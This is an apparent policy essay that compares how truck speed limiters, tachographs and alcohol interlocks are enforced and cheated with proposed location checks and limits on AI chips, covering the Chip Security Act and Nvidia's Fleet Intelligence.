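Some truck owners want a limiter because it saves money. Danish firms told their transport authority that they had lowered the setting from 90 to 85 km/h to save fuel, and a German hauliers' association reported that fuel consumption fell by 10% at 80 km/h. In a Canadian case study, more than 60% of the carriers' trucks had limiters before any law required them. This support must make the European rule much easier to enforce. The owner of an AI chip gets no comparable benefit from a cap on computation. The cap might lower the electricity bill, but the chip would also do less work.

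### How common tampering is

The 2013 evaluation found no evidence of significant fraud. But this finding rested on interviews with transport companies and on a survey that 17 of 27 governments and 22 of 72 other organisations completed. The governments of Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden did not respond, and Hungary reported problems with manipulation. Transport companies also have little reason to tell the Commission's consultants that cheating is widespread in their industry.

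Transport & Mobility Leuven acknowledged that literature from outside the EU described fraud as a problem. This is slightly misleading, because the clearest example, a 2008 study by Canada's transport ministry, examined Australia, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and the last two were EU members at the time. The study found frequent tampering, problems with test equipment and too few enforcement staff.

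Anderson had come to a similar view of Britain in research for its transport department in 1997 and 1998. He described growing tachograph fraud and judged that tampering with speed limiters was even more widespread. A limiter that takes its speed from the tachograph works properly only if neither device has been tampered with. Anderson could not say how many limiters had been altered, and he warned that hard figures on tachograph fraud were scarce too, because such offences are usually found only when the authorities look for them.

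Hansard (2000), the record of the UK Parliament, lists only 46 convictions for interfering with truck speed limiters in England and Wales in the financial year 1999–2000, when several hundred thousand heavy trucks were on the roads. So few convictions could mean that tampering was rare or that officials seldom caught it. Anderson's evidence favours poor detection. The experienced enforcement officers he cites did not expect better seals or cryptography to solve tachograph fraud, and thought the main difficulty was getting enforcement priorities right.

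Judging by motorway traffic in Europe, limiters restrain most trucks, but an unknown minority of owners and drivers disable them. Their trucks may be more dangerous than they would have been without the law because, according to Anderson, some manufacturers responded to limiters by fitting tyres and other parts rated for lower speeds. A truck that then went faster was exceeding what its parts could safely bear.

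### Catching a truck from outside

A police officer can use radar to spot a suspect speed limiter without opening the truck, because radar measures the truck's speed independently of every device on board. A truck doing 115 km/h on a level road almost certainly has a limiter that is broken, badly set or disabled.

Even so, Anderson found that police had difficulty getting a conviction when they stopped a speeding truck but could not find how anyone had altered it. The tachograph was sealed and apparently accurate, and it contradicted a good radar reading, so a seal meant to expose tampering helped the defence.

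In New South Wales, the prosecution does not have to find the fault in a truck's speed limiter or show who caused it. Limiters there must hold heavy trucks to 100 km/h. Under the text on the legal database AustLII, proof that a truck was travelling at more than 115 km/h is prima facie evidence that its limiter did not comply, which is enough unless the defendant produces evidence to the contrary. The person responsible for the vehicle commits the offence, and the maximum fine for a company is five times that for an individual.

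The gap between 100 and 115 km/h allows for error in the limiter or radar gun. As a defence, the defendant can also prove that the truck was stolen, or that the limiter was working but the circumstances prevented it from holding the speed down. The explanatory note to the 2004 NSW bill gives the slope of the road as an example of such a circumstance.

Other trucks can also make a broken limiter easy to notice, since nearly all of them are held to about the same speed and one that passes the rest is conspicuous. *Speeding lorry ends operator's involvement in industry*, on the trade site IOTA, describes a British case in which a company director said he had not noticed that he was overtaking other heavy trucks on the motorway. The traffic commissioner, the official who licenses operators, did not believe him and found it far more likely that he knew his limiter was not working.

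Australian authorities also prosecute people for having the means to tamper. *Transport boss convicted of speed limiter tampering* (2021), a notice from the national heavy-vehicle regulator (NHVR), reports that a company owner pleaded guilty in Adelaide to possessing a device for this purpose. The charge did not require measuring any truck's speed. According to Queensland Transport and Main Roads' *Speed limiter requirements*, a person who drives without a compliant limiter can commit an offence, and so can an operator who permits or influences them to do so.

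### Nvidia's limit on mining

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could hardly find any. Mining means repeating a calculation many times in the hope of a reward, and graphics cards did it well. In February, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, and that it would sell separate processors to miners. It said the limit involved the chip and its firmware as well as the driver, the software a computer uses to control the card. In May, it extended the limit to other new cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate" after the measure of mining speed.

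In March 2021, weeks after the first card with the limit went on sale, Nvidia confirmed that a driver it had released to developers had removed the limit by mistake. Mining software from other companies later restored part of the lost speed, and by May 2022 it restored all of it.

This history is a poor guide to how well a legally required limit would work. Nvidia was protecting its supply to gamers, and no inspector visited miners or fined them for running their cards at full speed. Limiting mining was also harder than limiting a truck, because a truck limiter acts only on speed, while the card had to detect which calculations were for mining and slow only those. Some proposals for AI chips, such as reports that distinguish training from other work, would need a similar ability.

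The failure of a limit can spread differently in trucks and graphics cards. Someone who tampers with a truck's speed limiter has to work on that truck, and other trucks stay limited. Once software that removes a card's mining limit is public, every owner of the same card can use it. The manufacturer released such a driver by accident, so even perfect policing of miners would not have prevented it. A regulator who relied on a limit in a chip would have to know which software the manufacturer was releasing, as well as what the chip's owner was doing.

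### What would expose an unrestricted chip?

The mining limit had no equivalent of a radar gun. From outside the building, a card mining at full speed looked the same as a restricted one. Anyone could estimate Ethereum's total mining speed from the network's public records, but the total did not show which cards produced it.

For an AI chip, the outside evidence would depend on what the limit covered. A laboratory can directly measure a cap on processing performance or on the links between chips, and the 2026 US rule for China requires this for samples before shipment. But this resembles a workshop inspection more than a roadside check, because the tester needs the chip. After export, the tester would need either the owner's cooperation or a right to enter the data centre.

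Electricity is easier to observe from a distance. A data centre's power supply caps how much computation it can do, and a utility can meter that power without going inside. Metering could help to check a limit on a site's total computation. It would be much less useful for checking a limit on training, since a data centre can also draw a great deal of power while answering users' questions.

A regulator could also check whether a company's declared chips could have trained the models it releases. If they could not, the declaration would be false. Tachograph enforcement often works this way, and Anderson found that officials detected most tampering through records of impossible journeys rather than technical examination. The check is less reliable for AI because the computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, whereas the distance between two cities is fixed. A surprisingly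 good model might therefore come from an illegal cluster or from a better training method.

The chip could also send a signed report on its own state. The report would be easy to collect and might be useful, but it would come from the device under suspicion, as did the tachograph record that contradicted the radar. A regulator would still want another measurement to compare it with.

The New South Wales rule could be a model for using such a measurement if one existed. Under the rule, when a truck is recorded at a speed that a compliant truck would rarely reach, the owner has to explain it. This works because radar is accurate and there are few innocent explanations for an extra 15 km/h on a level road. For most of the proposed chip limits, researchers would first have to find an external measurement that distinguishes restricted chips from unrestricted ones as clearly.

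## The tachograph and location checks on AI chips

A tachograph records what a driver does without limiting it, so it is the vehicle device most like a chip that reports on itself. A location check on an AI chip would also produce a record for inspectors, but the chip would sign the reply and a remote server would time it. Some of the evidence would therefore come from outside the device, which is helpful, as with a police radar gun pointed at a truck.

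### How the digital system works

Until 2006 most heavy vehicles in Europe recorded their speed with a stylus on a waxed paper disc that turned once every 24 hours. New vehicles since then have had digital tachographs. The gearbox sensor encrypts the pulses it sends to the cab, because some drivers had installed devices that altered the pulses on the way.

For this to work, the sensor and the vehicle unit need a shared secret key, and somebody has to set it up. Anderson, who had studied the plans in the 1990s, reviewed the results in *Monitoring and Metering* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. He writes that a telephone line that gave keys to garages would probably have invited abuse, since garage staff had already misused similar lines to get codes for stolen cars. Under the scheme he describes, a new vehicle unit accepts the first sensor that sends it a key and then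 ignores all others. A workshop needs a special card to replace a broken sensor, and the unit permanently logs each new pairing. In one model, though, the log showed the same error code for a new pairing as for a power cut.

Access to the vehicle unit depends on chip cards. Drivers carry one, hauliers have a company card for downloading data from their trucks, workshops have one for calibration, and police and inspectors use a control card to read the records.

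The cards and vehicle units authenticate each other with certificates, which are signed statements that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular holder. A root authority at the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy, certifies an authority in each country, and the national authorities certify the keys in cards and vehicle units. A Polish inspector's equipment can therefore check a Spanish driver's card without contacting Spain. This works only if the authorities guard a small number of important keys and issue cards to the right people.

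Manufacturers of vehicle units, sensors and cards need a security certificate as well as ordinary type approval. They get the certificate through the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. The manufacturer states which threats the product must resist and how it resists them, a licensed laboratory examines the design and tries to defeat the product's security, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work. Tachograph parts must reach the fourth of the scheme's seven assurance levels. They must also pass a tougher vulnerability test than that level normally requires, in which the laboratory assumes an attacker with a great deal of skill, time and equipment.

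A laboratory can evaluate a vehicle unit but not the garage that will install it. Under EU law, an approved workshop must inspect each tachograph's seals and calibration at least every two years. The haulier usually chooses and pays the workshop. In 1998 Anderson asked how anyone could load secret keys safely when the fitters were paid by the people the keys were meant to stop.

### Convictions in the paper era

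Anderson's 1998 study drew on a government survey of 1,060 British convictions for tachograph offences, 854 of drivers and 206 of operators (the firms that run the trucks). The table groups the convictions by what the offender did.

| Kind of offence | Drivers | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| False records, without tampering | 68% | 71% |
| Interfering with the sensor, cable or power supply | 25% | 21% |
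| Interfering with the recording unit | 5% | 7% |
| Remote-controlled devices | under 1% | under 1% |

More than two-thirds of these offences therefore needed no technical skill. Drivers gave false times, places or names, or kept records that made it look as if more people had shared the driving. The tachograph worked properly, so better seals would not have helped.

These figures cover only what the authorities caught, which may differ from what people did. Only six convictions involved remote-controlled devices, but officers believed that these devices were spreading and were very hard to find. Anderson also reports that informed people in Britain agreed that perhaps 5–10% of drivers offended persistently and about half occasionally. The persistent offenders tended to work for particular operators. When inspectors looked closely at those firms' vehicles, 20–40% showed signs of past tampering.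 The numbers are rough, but they suggest that much of the cheating was a business practice rather than the work of lone drivers.

Newer technology also made one kind of tampering more common and the tachograph's evidence less reliable. The oldest tachographs took their speed from a rotating cable, which tended to break if anyone jammed it. After manufacturers switched to electrical pulses, convictions for interfering with the supply rose tenfold. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but Anderson thought electrical signals were easier to interfere with.

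### What digital records changed

Anderson objected to the digital tachograph mainly because it did not clearly address false records, the largest category in the survey. He revisited the subject in 2007 and found that he had mostly predicted the problems correctly.

The changeover from paper to digital tachographs took fourteen years, longer than most trucks last. This helped dishonest firms, which could run vehicles of both kinds in the meantime and split a driver's hours between them. By 2008 about 20% of vehicles had digital tachographs, somewhat more than Anderson would have expected. He suspected that some operators had switched early because the new devices were easier to cheat. That is possible, but honest firms also had a reason to switch early, since digital data makes it easier to manage a fleet.

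Encryption protects data on its way from the sensor to the vehicle unit, but it can't correct a sensor that has measured false motion, so the unit then receives a wrong speed in a valid message. This became such a problem that in 2009 the EU banned devices that alter the data before encryption and required governments to check for them.

Workshop cards were another weak point, because a dishonest workshop could use one to erase evidence. British mechanics have to pass a criminal-records check to get a card. But Anderson writes that the offender was often a company, and that Britain did not license the companies themselves. The owner of a convicted firm could set up a new one with somebody else named as director.

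Many drivers had more than one card, although this is illegal everywhere in the EU. Some borrowed a card from a friend, and others had addresses in two countries and applied in both. The EU set up a database called Tachonet to catch duplicate applications, but Anderson thought it did not work very well, partly because a driver might give a middle name in one country and leave it out in another. Countries have had to share data with it since 2018.

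The digital record also held less detail than the paper one. An experienced inspector could sense from the speed trace on a paper chart that something was wrong, or work out roughly which route the truck had taken. The digital system replaced much of that detail with a simple result showing whether the driver had broken the rules, partly because the card chosen for drivers was a smartcard with little memory. Germany had wanted a card that could hold detailed records, but France insisted on the smartcard after lobbying by its smartcard industry.

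Judges also found the digital signatures difficult. The signatures appeared as long strings of characters on small printed tickets, and no approved equipment existed to verify them. Police responded by treating the data like any other evidence. They copied a firm's computer disks, sealed the copies in bags, gave one to the defence and kept a paper log of who had done what. If a government uses a chip's signed report as evidence in a prosecution, it will probably need similar arrangements to explain the report to the court.

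According to Anderson, nobody had collected statistics comparing fraud on the two systems. Officials thought they could spot unrealistic journeys about as well as before, but found it harder to locate the devices behind them. Anderson concluded that Europe had needed more enforcement rather than new technology.

The clearest evidence for this is a change in British law. Officers used to be able to issue roadside fines only for ongoing offences. If the records showed an earlier offence, they had to prosecute the driver in court months later, and foreign drivers often did not appear. In March 2018 Britain let officers issue roadside fines for past offences too, and the number of fines rose nearly tenfold. The increase suggests that tachographs had already been recording many offences that officers couldn't easily punish, though it doesn't prove that fraud fell afterwards.

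### Satellites, second sensors and roadside radio

Vehicles registered since 2012 have needed a second source of motion data to check for false signals from the gearbox sensor. The "smart" tachograph, which the EU has required in newly registered vehicles since June 2019, also has a satellite receiver. If the gearbox sensor reports a standstill while another source shows that the truck is moving, the unit records the conflict.

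Satellite positions are good evidence only if the signals are real. Ordinary navigation receivers can't verify that a signal came from a satellite, and false signals have become cheaper to produce. The second version of the smart tachograph therefore uses Galileo, the European satellite system, which adds a form of digital signature to its navigation data. This authentication service became fully operational only in 2025, two years after the first new trucks had to carry the device. The second version also records border crossings automatically, and the places where the truck loads and unloads.

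The EU made owners replace older devices this time instead of waiting for the trucks to wear out. The second smart version has been required in newly registered vehicles since August 2023. Trucks that cross borders needed it by the end of 2024 if they had a paper or early digital tachograph, and by August 2025 if they had the first smart version. Since July 2026 it has also been required in vans over 2.5 tonnes that carry goods across borders. These deadlines greatly shortened how long a firm could profit from running several generations of device at once.

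Automatically recorded positions should make some of the most common false records harder to maintain. A driver who names the wrong starting village will have trouble explaining a satellite position 200 km away. The positions are much less useful against a driver with a borrowed card, because the truck went where the record shows. In 2020, Anderson thought it was too early to know how well the smart tachograph would work.

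Officers can also read some of the data by short-range radio while a truck drives past. These data include signs of possible manipulation, such as a missing card or conflicting motion data. EU law does not allow an automatic fine based on these data alone. An officer has to stop and inspect the truck first, so the radio link mainly helps police decide which trucks to stop.

### How a timed reply limits where a chip can be

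Location checks on AI chips would help in the same way, by showing inspectors where to look. The server's challenge is a new random number each time, so the chip can't prepare its signed reply in advance. The signature identifies the chip only if the chip's key exists nowhere else.

If the reply takes a time *t*, the distance *d* to the chip can be no more than half that time multiplied by the speed of light *c*, about 300 km per millisecond:

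*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

Suppose a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 8 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 300 × 8 / 2 = 1,200 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,970 km from Singapore and the Chinese mainland is farther, so the chip can't be in either. Any reply within 13 milliseconds would rule out both.

A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location. If the reply arrives after 20 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km, an area that includes Shenzhen but also Malaysia, Thailand and much of Indonesia.

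Legally located chips will sometimes reply slowly too, because light travels through optical fibre at only about 200 km per millisecond, cables rarely run straight, and computing the signature takes time. Jakarta is about 890 km from Singapore and even farther from China. If the cable between Jakarta and Singapore is 50% longer than the straight line, the round trip takes 2 × 1,335 / 200 = 13.4 milliseconds. A legal chip in Jakarta would then fail to show that it was outside China. A server in Jakarta would solve the problem, so the system needs enough servers near the places where people keep chips.

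*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that timing a chip's replies is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify, and precise enough for export controls. Satellite positioning suits trucks better because they are usually outdoors and an inspector may need to know which town a truck was in. AI chips sit inside buildings, and export officials mainly want to know which country they are in.

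The institute also recommended a central registry of chips. To make use of a chip's location, an inspector needs to know where the chip is supposed to be. This is rarely an issue with trucks, since a truck may go almost anywhere as long as the driver rests.

### What CSET recommends

In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 CSET study, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen set out the assessment that Feldgoise had described to Tavenner. Two methods met their four criteria, timed signals and physical inspections, and they consider timed signals more cost-effective and easier to scale. They also rate timed signals as more robust than other kinds of geolocation, inventory software, video inspections, or having owners mail in chips for examination.

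The researchers expect location checks to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They do not present the checks as a complete answer to smuggling. They warn of significant shortcomings that reduce the checks' value, and believe these have received too little attention. They would therefore keep physical inspections to follow up the leads. European police use the tachograph's radio link in a similar way, and an officer still inspects the truck.

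Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen recommend that regulators start flexibly and let each responsible company choose its own method. After a test period, BIS could require the methods that work best or leave the choice open. The EU did roughly the reverse with digital tachographs, writing a detailed common specification and then spending years correcting it. Anderson's experience with electricity meters supports a test period. He had helped design prepayment meters for South Africa, and some early models gave customers free credit when the voltage dropped, because nobody had specified a test for that. One manufacturer had to withdraw 100,000 meters. Anderson concluded that prolonged field testing is essential.

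But a flexible start also lets companies with something to hide choose the weakest method. CSET proposes making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be and reporting when it is somewhere else, even after the chip has changed hands several times. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. British tachograph enforcement had no comparable body in the 1990s. Courts did not report convictions centrally, so repeat offenders could look like first offenders in each new court.

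The study also proposes that an independent organisation certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The history of tachograph workshops supports this proposal. A workshop that depends on hauliers for its income has a reason to overlook a broken seal, and a chip designer might likewise be slow to report a cloud company whose business it relies on.

### The Chip Security Act

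The Chip Security Act would make some form of location check compulsory. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 and have since tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered in the House, would require data-centre AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" when exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether the chip has illegally gone to a destination of concern.

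Besides timed location signals, the amendment would allow periodic audits at the buyer's approved site, or periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another company the Commerce Department considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The amendment does not direct the department to require hardware changes or anything that could hinder the chip, such as a kill switch. It also does not cover chips inside the United States.

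The table shows the deadlines as they would fall if the amendment became law on 31 December 2026.

| Step for the Commerce Department | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Propose a rule | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Issue the final rule and require a mechanism | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Report on stronger mechanisms | 2 years, then yearly for 3 years | December 2028 for the first |
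| Require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses | 2 years after that assessment | December 2030 for the first |

In the LessWrong post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objected that these periods are far too long, given the speed of AI development. Rehman also pointed out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the second objection is a good one. An audit on a known date would have done little to stop the smuggler CNAS described in Malaysia, who had staged an installation for inspectors.

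The version that a House committee approved in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". Huizenga's amendment requires it only to the extent consistent with the Commerce Department's own report to Congress, which lets the department set much of the standard that it will later enforce. The amendment also allows the department to waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much and there are enough foreign chips not subject to them. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

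Chips already abroad appear to fall outside the requirement unless someone exports or transfers them again. The US government can't order a retrofit abroad as the EU did with old tachographs, but it could offer software for older chips and make new sales conditional on using it.

One part of the amendment resembles a Common Criteria evaluation. It requires the reports on stronger mechanisms to examine how susceptible each method is to tampering and estimate the cost of circumventing it at scale. The cost estimate is useful because no mechanism is perfectly secure and a smuggler will compare the cost with the profit.

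The industry disagrees with some lawmakers about whether location tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster acknowledged that they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Independent researchers have also been fairly optimistic. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes several methods that governments could put in place in about a year.

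The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills being considered for the Senate's version. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip measures that members of his committee want in the final package (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His support considerably improves the Chip Security Act's chances, but Congress had not enacted it by early December.

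### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has itself started to require location checks of some customers. Its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, was optional at first. Later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, but it gave no starting date. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are where they should be.

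Customers install a small program on each server. It reads data such as temperature, power use and errors, but can't change the server's settings. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can see what it collects. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the service uses this kind of data and communication delays to estimate a chip's location.

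The service also checks whether anyone has altered the chip's firmware. The chip measures its own state and signs the measurements with a key that Nvidia has certified. A separate Nvidia service then compares them with the values for genuine firmware and returns a pass or a fail, as Nvidia explains in its technical introduction. The check runs every day or whenever the customer requests it, whereas a workshop may inspect a tachograph only once every two years.

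However, the signed checks work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Customers can still monitor Hopper chips with Fleet Intelligence, but they get no cryptographic confirmation of what the chips are running. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 chips. That is substantial for a tool that customers could ignore a year ago, but it is less than a quarter of the estimated 450,000 chips diverted to China, a figure Tavenner cites.

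Nvidia also designs the chip, sells it, runs the service that checks it and chooses which customers must take part. CSET recommended an independent operator to avoid this kind of conflict of interest. Nvidia currently has reasons to be strict. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions from Congress about export controls in the same week as the announcement, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Those reasons may weaken when political attention moves elsewhere, and no supplier would want to lose a neocloud that buys billions of dollars of chips.

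Even so, Fleet Intelligence has weakened the argument that location checks are infeasible. If Nvidia can run such a service for 100,000 chips in other companies' data centres, the main remaining technical question is how well it works when an owner does not want to cooperate. The neoclouds that comply willingly will provide little evidence on that.

### What happens after a chip fails a check

A chip may fail to respond to a location check because a smuggler has moved it, or because of a power cut, a broken cable or a bad software update. Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce could require companies to report a chip whose location they can't confirm, but it would have to take into account a reasonable time to verify or repair the location mechanism.

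Innocent failures could take up much of the inspectors' time. Anderson estimated that static electricity destroys perhaps 1% of tachograph driver cards each year. The law lets drivers carry on for 15 days while they wait for a new card, and the innocent failures make it hard to prosecute a driver who occasionally destroys one on purpose. If 1% of chips stopped responding each year for innocent reasons, Nvidia's 100,000 would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year, or nearly three a day. A system that covered several million chips would produce a hundred or more a day.

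BIS is poorly prepared for that many leads. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained. Tao Burga of the think tank Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*) that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after export. Location checks could therefore help a small staff concentrate on the most suspicious cases. But if Congress funded the checks but not more inspectors, many of the leads would go uninvestigated.

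BIS would also need to be able to act on what it found. A British officer who discovers an old offence in tachograph records can fine the driver on the spot. An American official who learns that a chip has left a data centre in Malaysia usually needs the Malaysian government's help to enter the building, and may have no power over the company that moved the chip. The official can penalise an American seller that broke the rules, or block further exports to the buyer. These penalties are serious for a company that wants more chips, but not for a shell company set up to make one purchase.

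A chip can also pass every location check while a customer in another country uses it over the internet. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access, arguing that buyers could otherwise get around export restrictions by renting computing power from data centres in third countries. To enforce the rule, officials need to know who is using the chip. Under tachograph law, the driver's card is meant to identify the user, but drivers have used borrowed and duplicate cards for decades, which suggests that identifying the user may be harder than locating the machine.

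## Alcohol interlocks and licences for AI chips

An alcohol interlock keeps a driver who fails a breath test from starting the car, whereas a tachograph only records an offence. Several proposals would similarly let an AI chip run only while it holds a valid licence. Interlocks are also easier to evaluate than truck limiters. Every heavy truck in Europe must have a limiter, but only some drunk drivers get an interlock, so researchers can compare them with the rest.

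### From breath sample to service visit

The first interlock designers tried to test the driver's skill rather than measure alcohol. One prototype measured reaction time, but it produced many false alarms because people's reactions vary so much. Elder, Voas and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes*, date the first breath-based interlock to 1970. It was unreliable in some conditions and had too few protections against cheating. In the 1990s, manufacturers introduced a generation that was harder to cheat.

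To start a car with a modern interlock, the driver has to blow in a pattern that takes practice, which makes it harder for an untrained friend to blow instead. The device checks that the sample is a full and genuine breath, compares the alcohol level with a preset threshold, and allows or blocks the start. The driver must give more samples at random times on the road, and many newer models photograph whoever is blowing. The device logs every result. About every 30 days the driver takes the car to a service centre, where staff can download the log and look for failed tests and signs of tampering.

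Elder and colleagues judged that these features, together with the monthly visit, made it very difficult to circumvent the interlock undetected. But under the model standard that NHTSA issued in 1992, the device could not identify for certain who had blown into it, and nobody learned of an attempt to cheat until the next visit. By 2011 manufacturers were working on interlocks that would shut down unless the driver brought the car in within about two days of such an attempt.

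NHTSA revised the standard in *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013), but it is only a guideline until a state adopts it. A rule published by the Wisconsin Legislature, for example, requires every device to meet or exceed it. States also decide what happens to a driver with a bad log, and many extend the interlock order. Elder and colleagues suggested removing the interlock only after several months without a failed test. They would also require proof that the car was in use, since an offender could otherwise park it until the order ended.

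### Large effects that end with the order

In the only randomised trial, researchers in Maryland assigned drivers with several alcohol offences, who had just regained their licences, to an interlock programme or a control group. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Alcohol Ignition Interlocks* reports that 17 of 698 drivers in the interlock group reoffended (2.4%), compared with 46 of 689 in the control group (6.7%). The interlock group's rate was 64% lower, and Cochrane's *Alcohol ignition interlocks may stop repeat drink driving offences* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 79% for the reduction. Only about 64% of the drivers in the programme had an interlock fitted, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

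The Community Guide's *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving* also reports that re-arrests fell by a median of 67% across 13 studies while the interlock was in the car. After it was removed, re-arrest rates returned to about those of offenders who had never had one.

Most of these studies were not randomised. They compared offenders with interlocks to offenders with suspended licences, and the interlock groups tended to be older and have higher incomes. *Do alcohol control policies work?*, a later assessment of such reviews, rated the review by Elder and colleagues at high risk of bias and called interlocks only "possibly beneficial". That seems too cautious. The randomised trial found nearly the same effect as the other studies, and differences between the groups can't easily explain why re-arrests rose sharply among the same people once their interlocks were removed.

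The evidence on crashes is much weaker and depends on the comparison group. In Quebec, first-time offenders with interlocks crashed about 3.6 times as often as those with suspended licences, and repeat offenders about twice as often. This is probably because people with interlocks can legally drive and so drive more. In California, drivers with interlocks had a crash rate similar to that of ordinary drivers.

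### The offenders who never fit one

Participation in the programmes Elder and colleagues reviewed ranged from under 1% to 64% of offenders, with a median of 13%. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* puts the installation rate at about 20% in 2013. If a fifth of offenders fit an interlock and their reoffending falls by 67%, total reoffending falls by only about 13%, assuming they would otherwise have reoffended as often as other offenders.

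New Mexico made interlocks compulsory for serious and repeat offenders in 2003 and for everyone convicted of drunk driving in 2006, with subsidies for people on low incomes. Yet by 2006 only a quarter of drivers arrested for drunk driving had been through the programme. Courts did not convict about a third of those arrested, and others avoided the device by declaring that they had no car, though some of them presumably kept driving other people's cars.

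Whether offenders choose an interlock depends heavily on the alternative. Only 10–20% choose one over a short licence suspension, partly because many people with suspended licences drive anyway and are rarely caught. When the alternative was house arrest with electronic monitoring, about two-thirds chose the interlock.

Laws that cover all convicted drivers may still save lives. *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 review, cites one study that linked such laws to 15% fewer alcohol-related deaths, and another that found 26% fewer drunk drivers in fatal crashes than in states with no interlock law. The second figure looks too large for interlocks alone to explain. Elder and colleagues estimate that 35–40% of drinking drivers who die in crashes have an earlier offence, so a 13% cut in reoffending would prevent about 5% of those deaths. Either many more offenders fitted interlocks in the states with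 these laws, the laws deterred other people, or the states differed in other ways.

### Speed limiters for convicted speeders

Several American states are now applying the same kind of order to speeding. Virginia was the first, on 1 July 2026, according to *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* (Boleman, 2026). Judges may order a speed limiter for reckless driving, and must order one for 60 days to six months if the driver exceeded 100 mph. Drivers with too many penalty points can accept nine months with the device instead of a 90-day suspension, according to the Virginia DMV's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program (ISAP)*.

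The device uses satellite positioning to find which road the car is on, looks up the speed limit there and stops the driver from accelerating past it. It cannot apply the brakes or switch off the engine. For merging or emergencies, the driver can exceed the limit by 5 mph for 30 seconds, but only twice before switching off the car (Hurd (2026), in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'*).

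Virginia gave its speed assistance programme to the agency that already runs its alcohol interlocks. The Code of Virginia's *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* requires the device to record every attempt at tampering. Tampering is a crime that can lead to jail, and one driver has already got into trouble for it. The manufacturer says its devices also send a notification if someone removes or alters them, so the agency need not wait for a service visit to find out.

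Harmon (2026), in *Virginia reckless driving program installs 90 devices in first 3 months*, reports that by mid-October the state had made 145 referrals and installers had fitted 90 devices. That is 62% of referrals, far above the usual rate for interlocks, and some of the other drivers may still have been waiting for theirs. Hurd reports that offenders tend to prefer the device to a licence that only lets them commute.

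The detailed rules came later than the devices. The agency announced only on 27 July, in its *Notice of Intended Regulatory Action* (2026), that it intended to consider the regulation the law requires. Early users have also reported wrong speed limits (Knutsson, *States put speed-limiting devices in reckless drivers' cars*, 2026). A small positioning error can make the device apply the 35-mph limit of an adjacent street to a car on a 65-mph highway. A chip licence valid only in certain countries would also depend on location, but it could usually tolerate an error of many kilometres.

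Other places have chosen different triggers and dates, as the table shows. *Super-Speeder Law Takes One Big Leap Forward* (Sussman, 2026) describes the New York plan.

| Place | Start | Drivers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | October 2026, as a pilot until 2031 | High-risk drivers with a history of extreme or repeated speeding |
| New York City | 26 May 2027, if the council passes its bill | Owners with 16 school-zone camera tickets in 12 months |
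| Washington State | January 2029 | Drivers convicted of excessive speeding or reckless driving |

Illinois also passed a law in 2026 requiring the devices for drivers with two offences in a year (Miletich, *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*). New York will have particular trouble with enforcement. The state can revoke the registration of an owner who refuses the device, but 32% of the drivers with more than 16 tickets have plates from other states. The city says these drivers must comply too, but it has not yet explained how it will enforce this.

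### An allowance of computation

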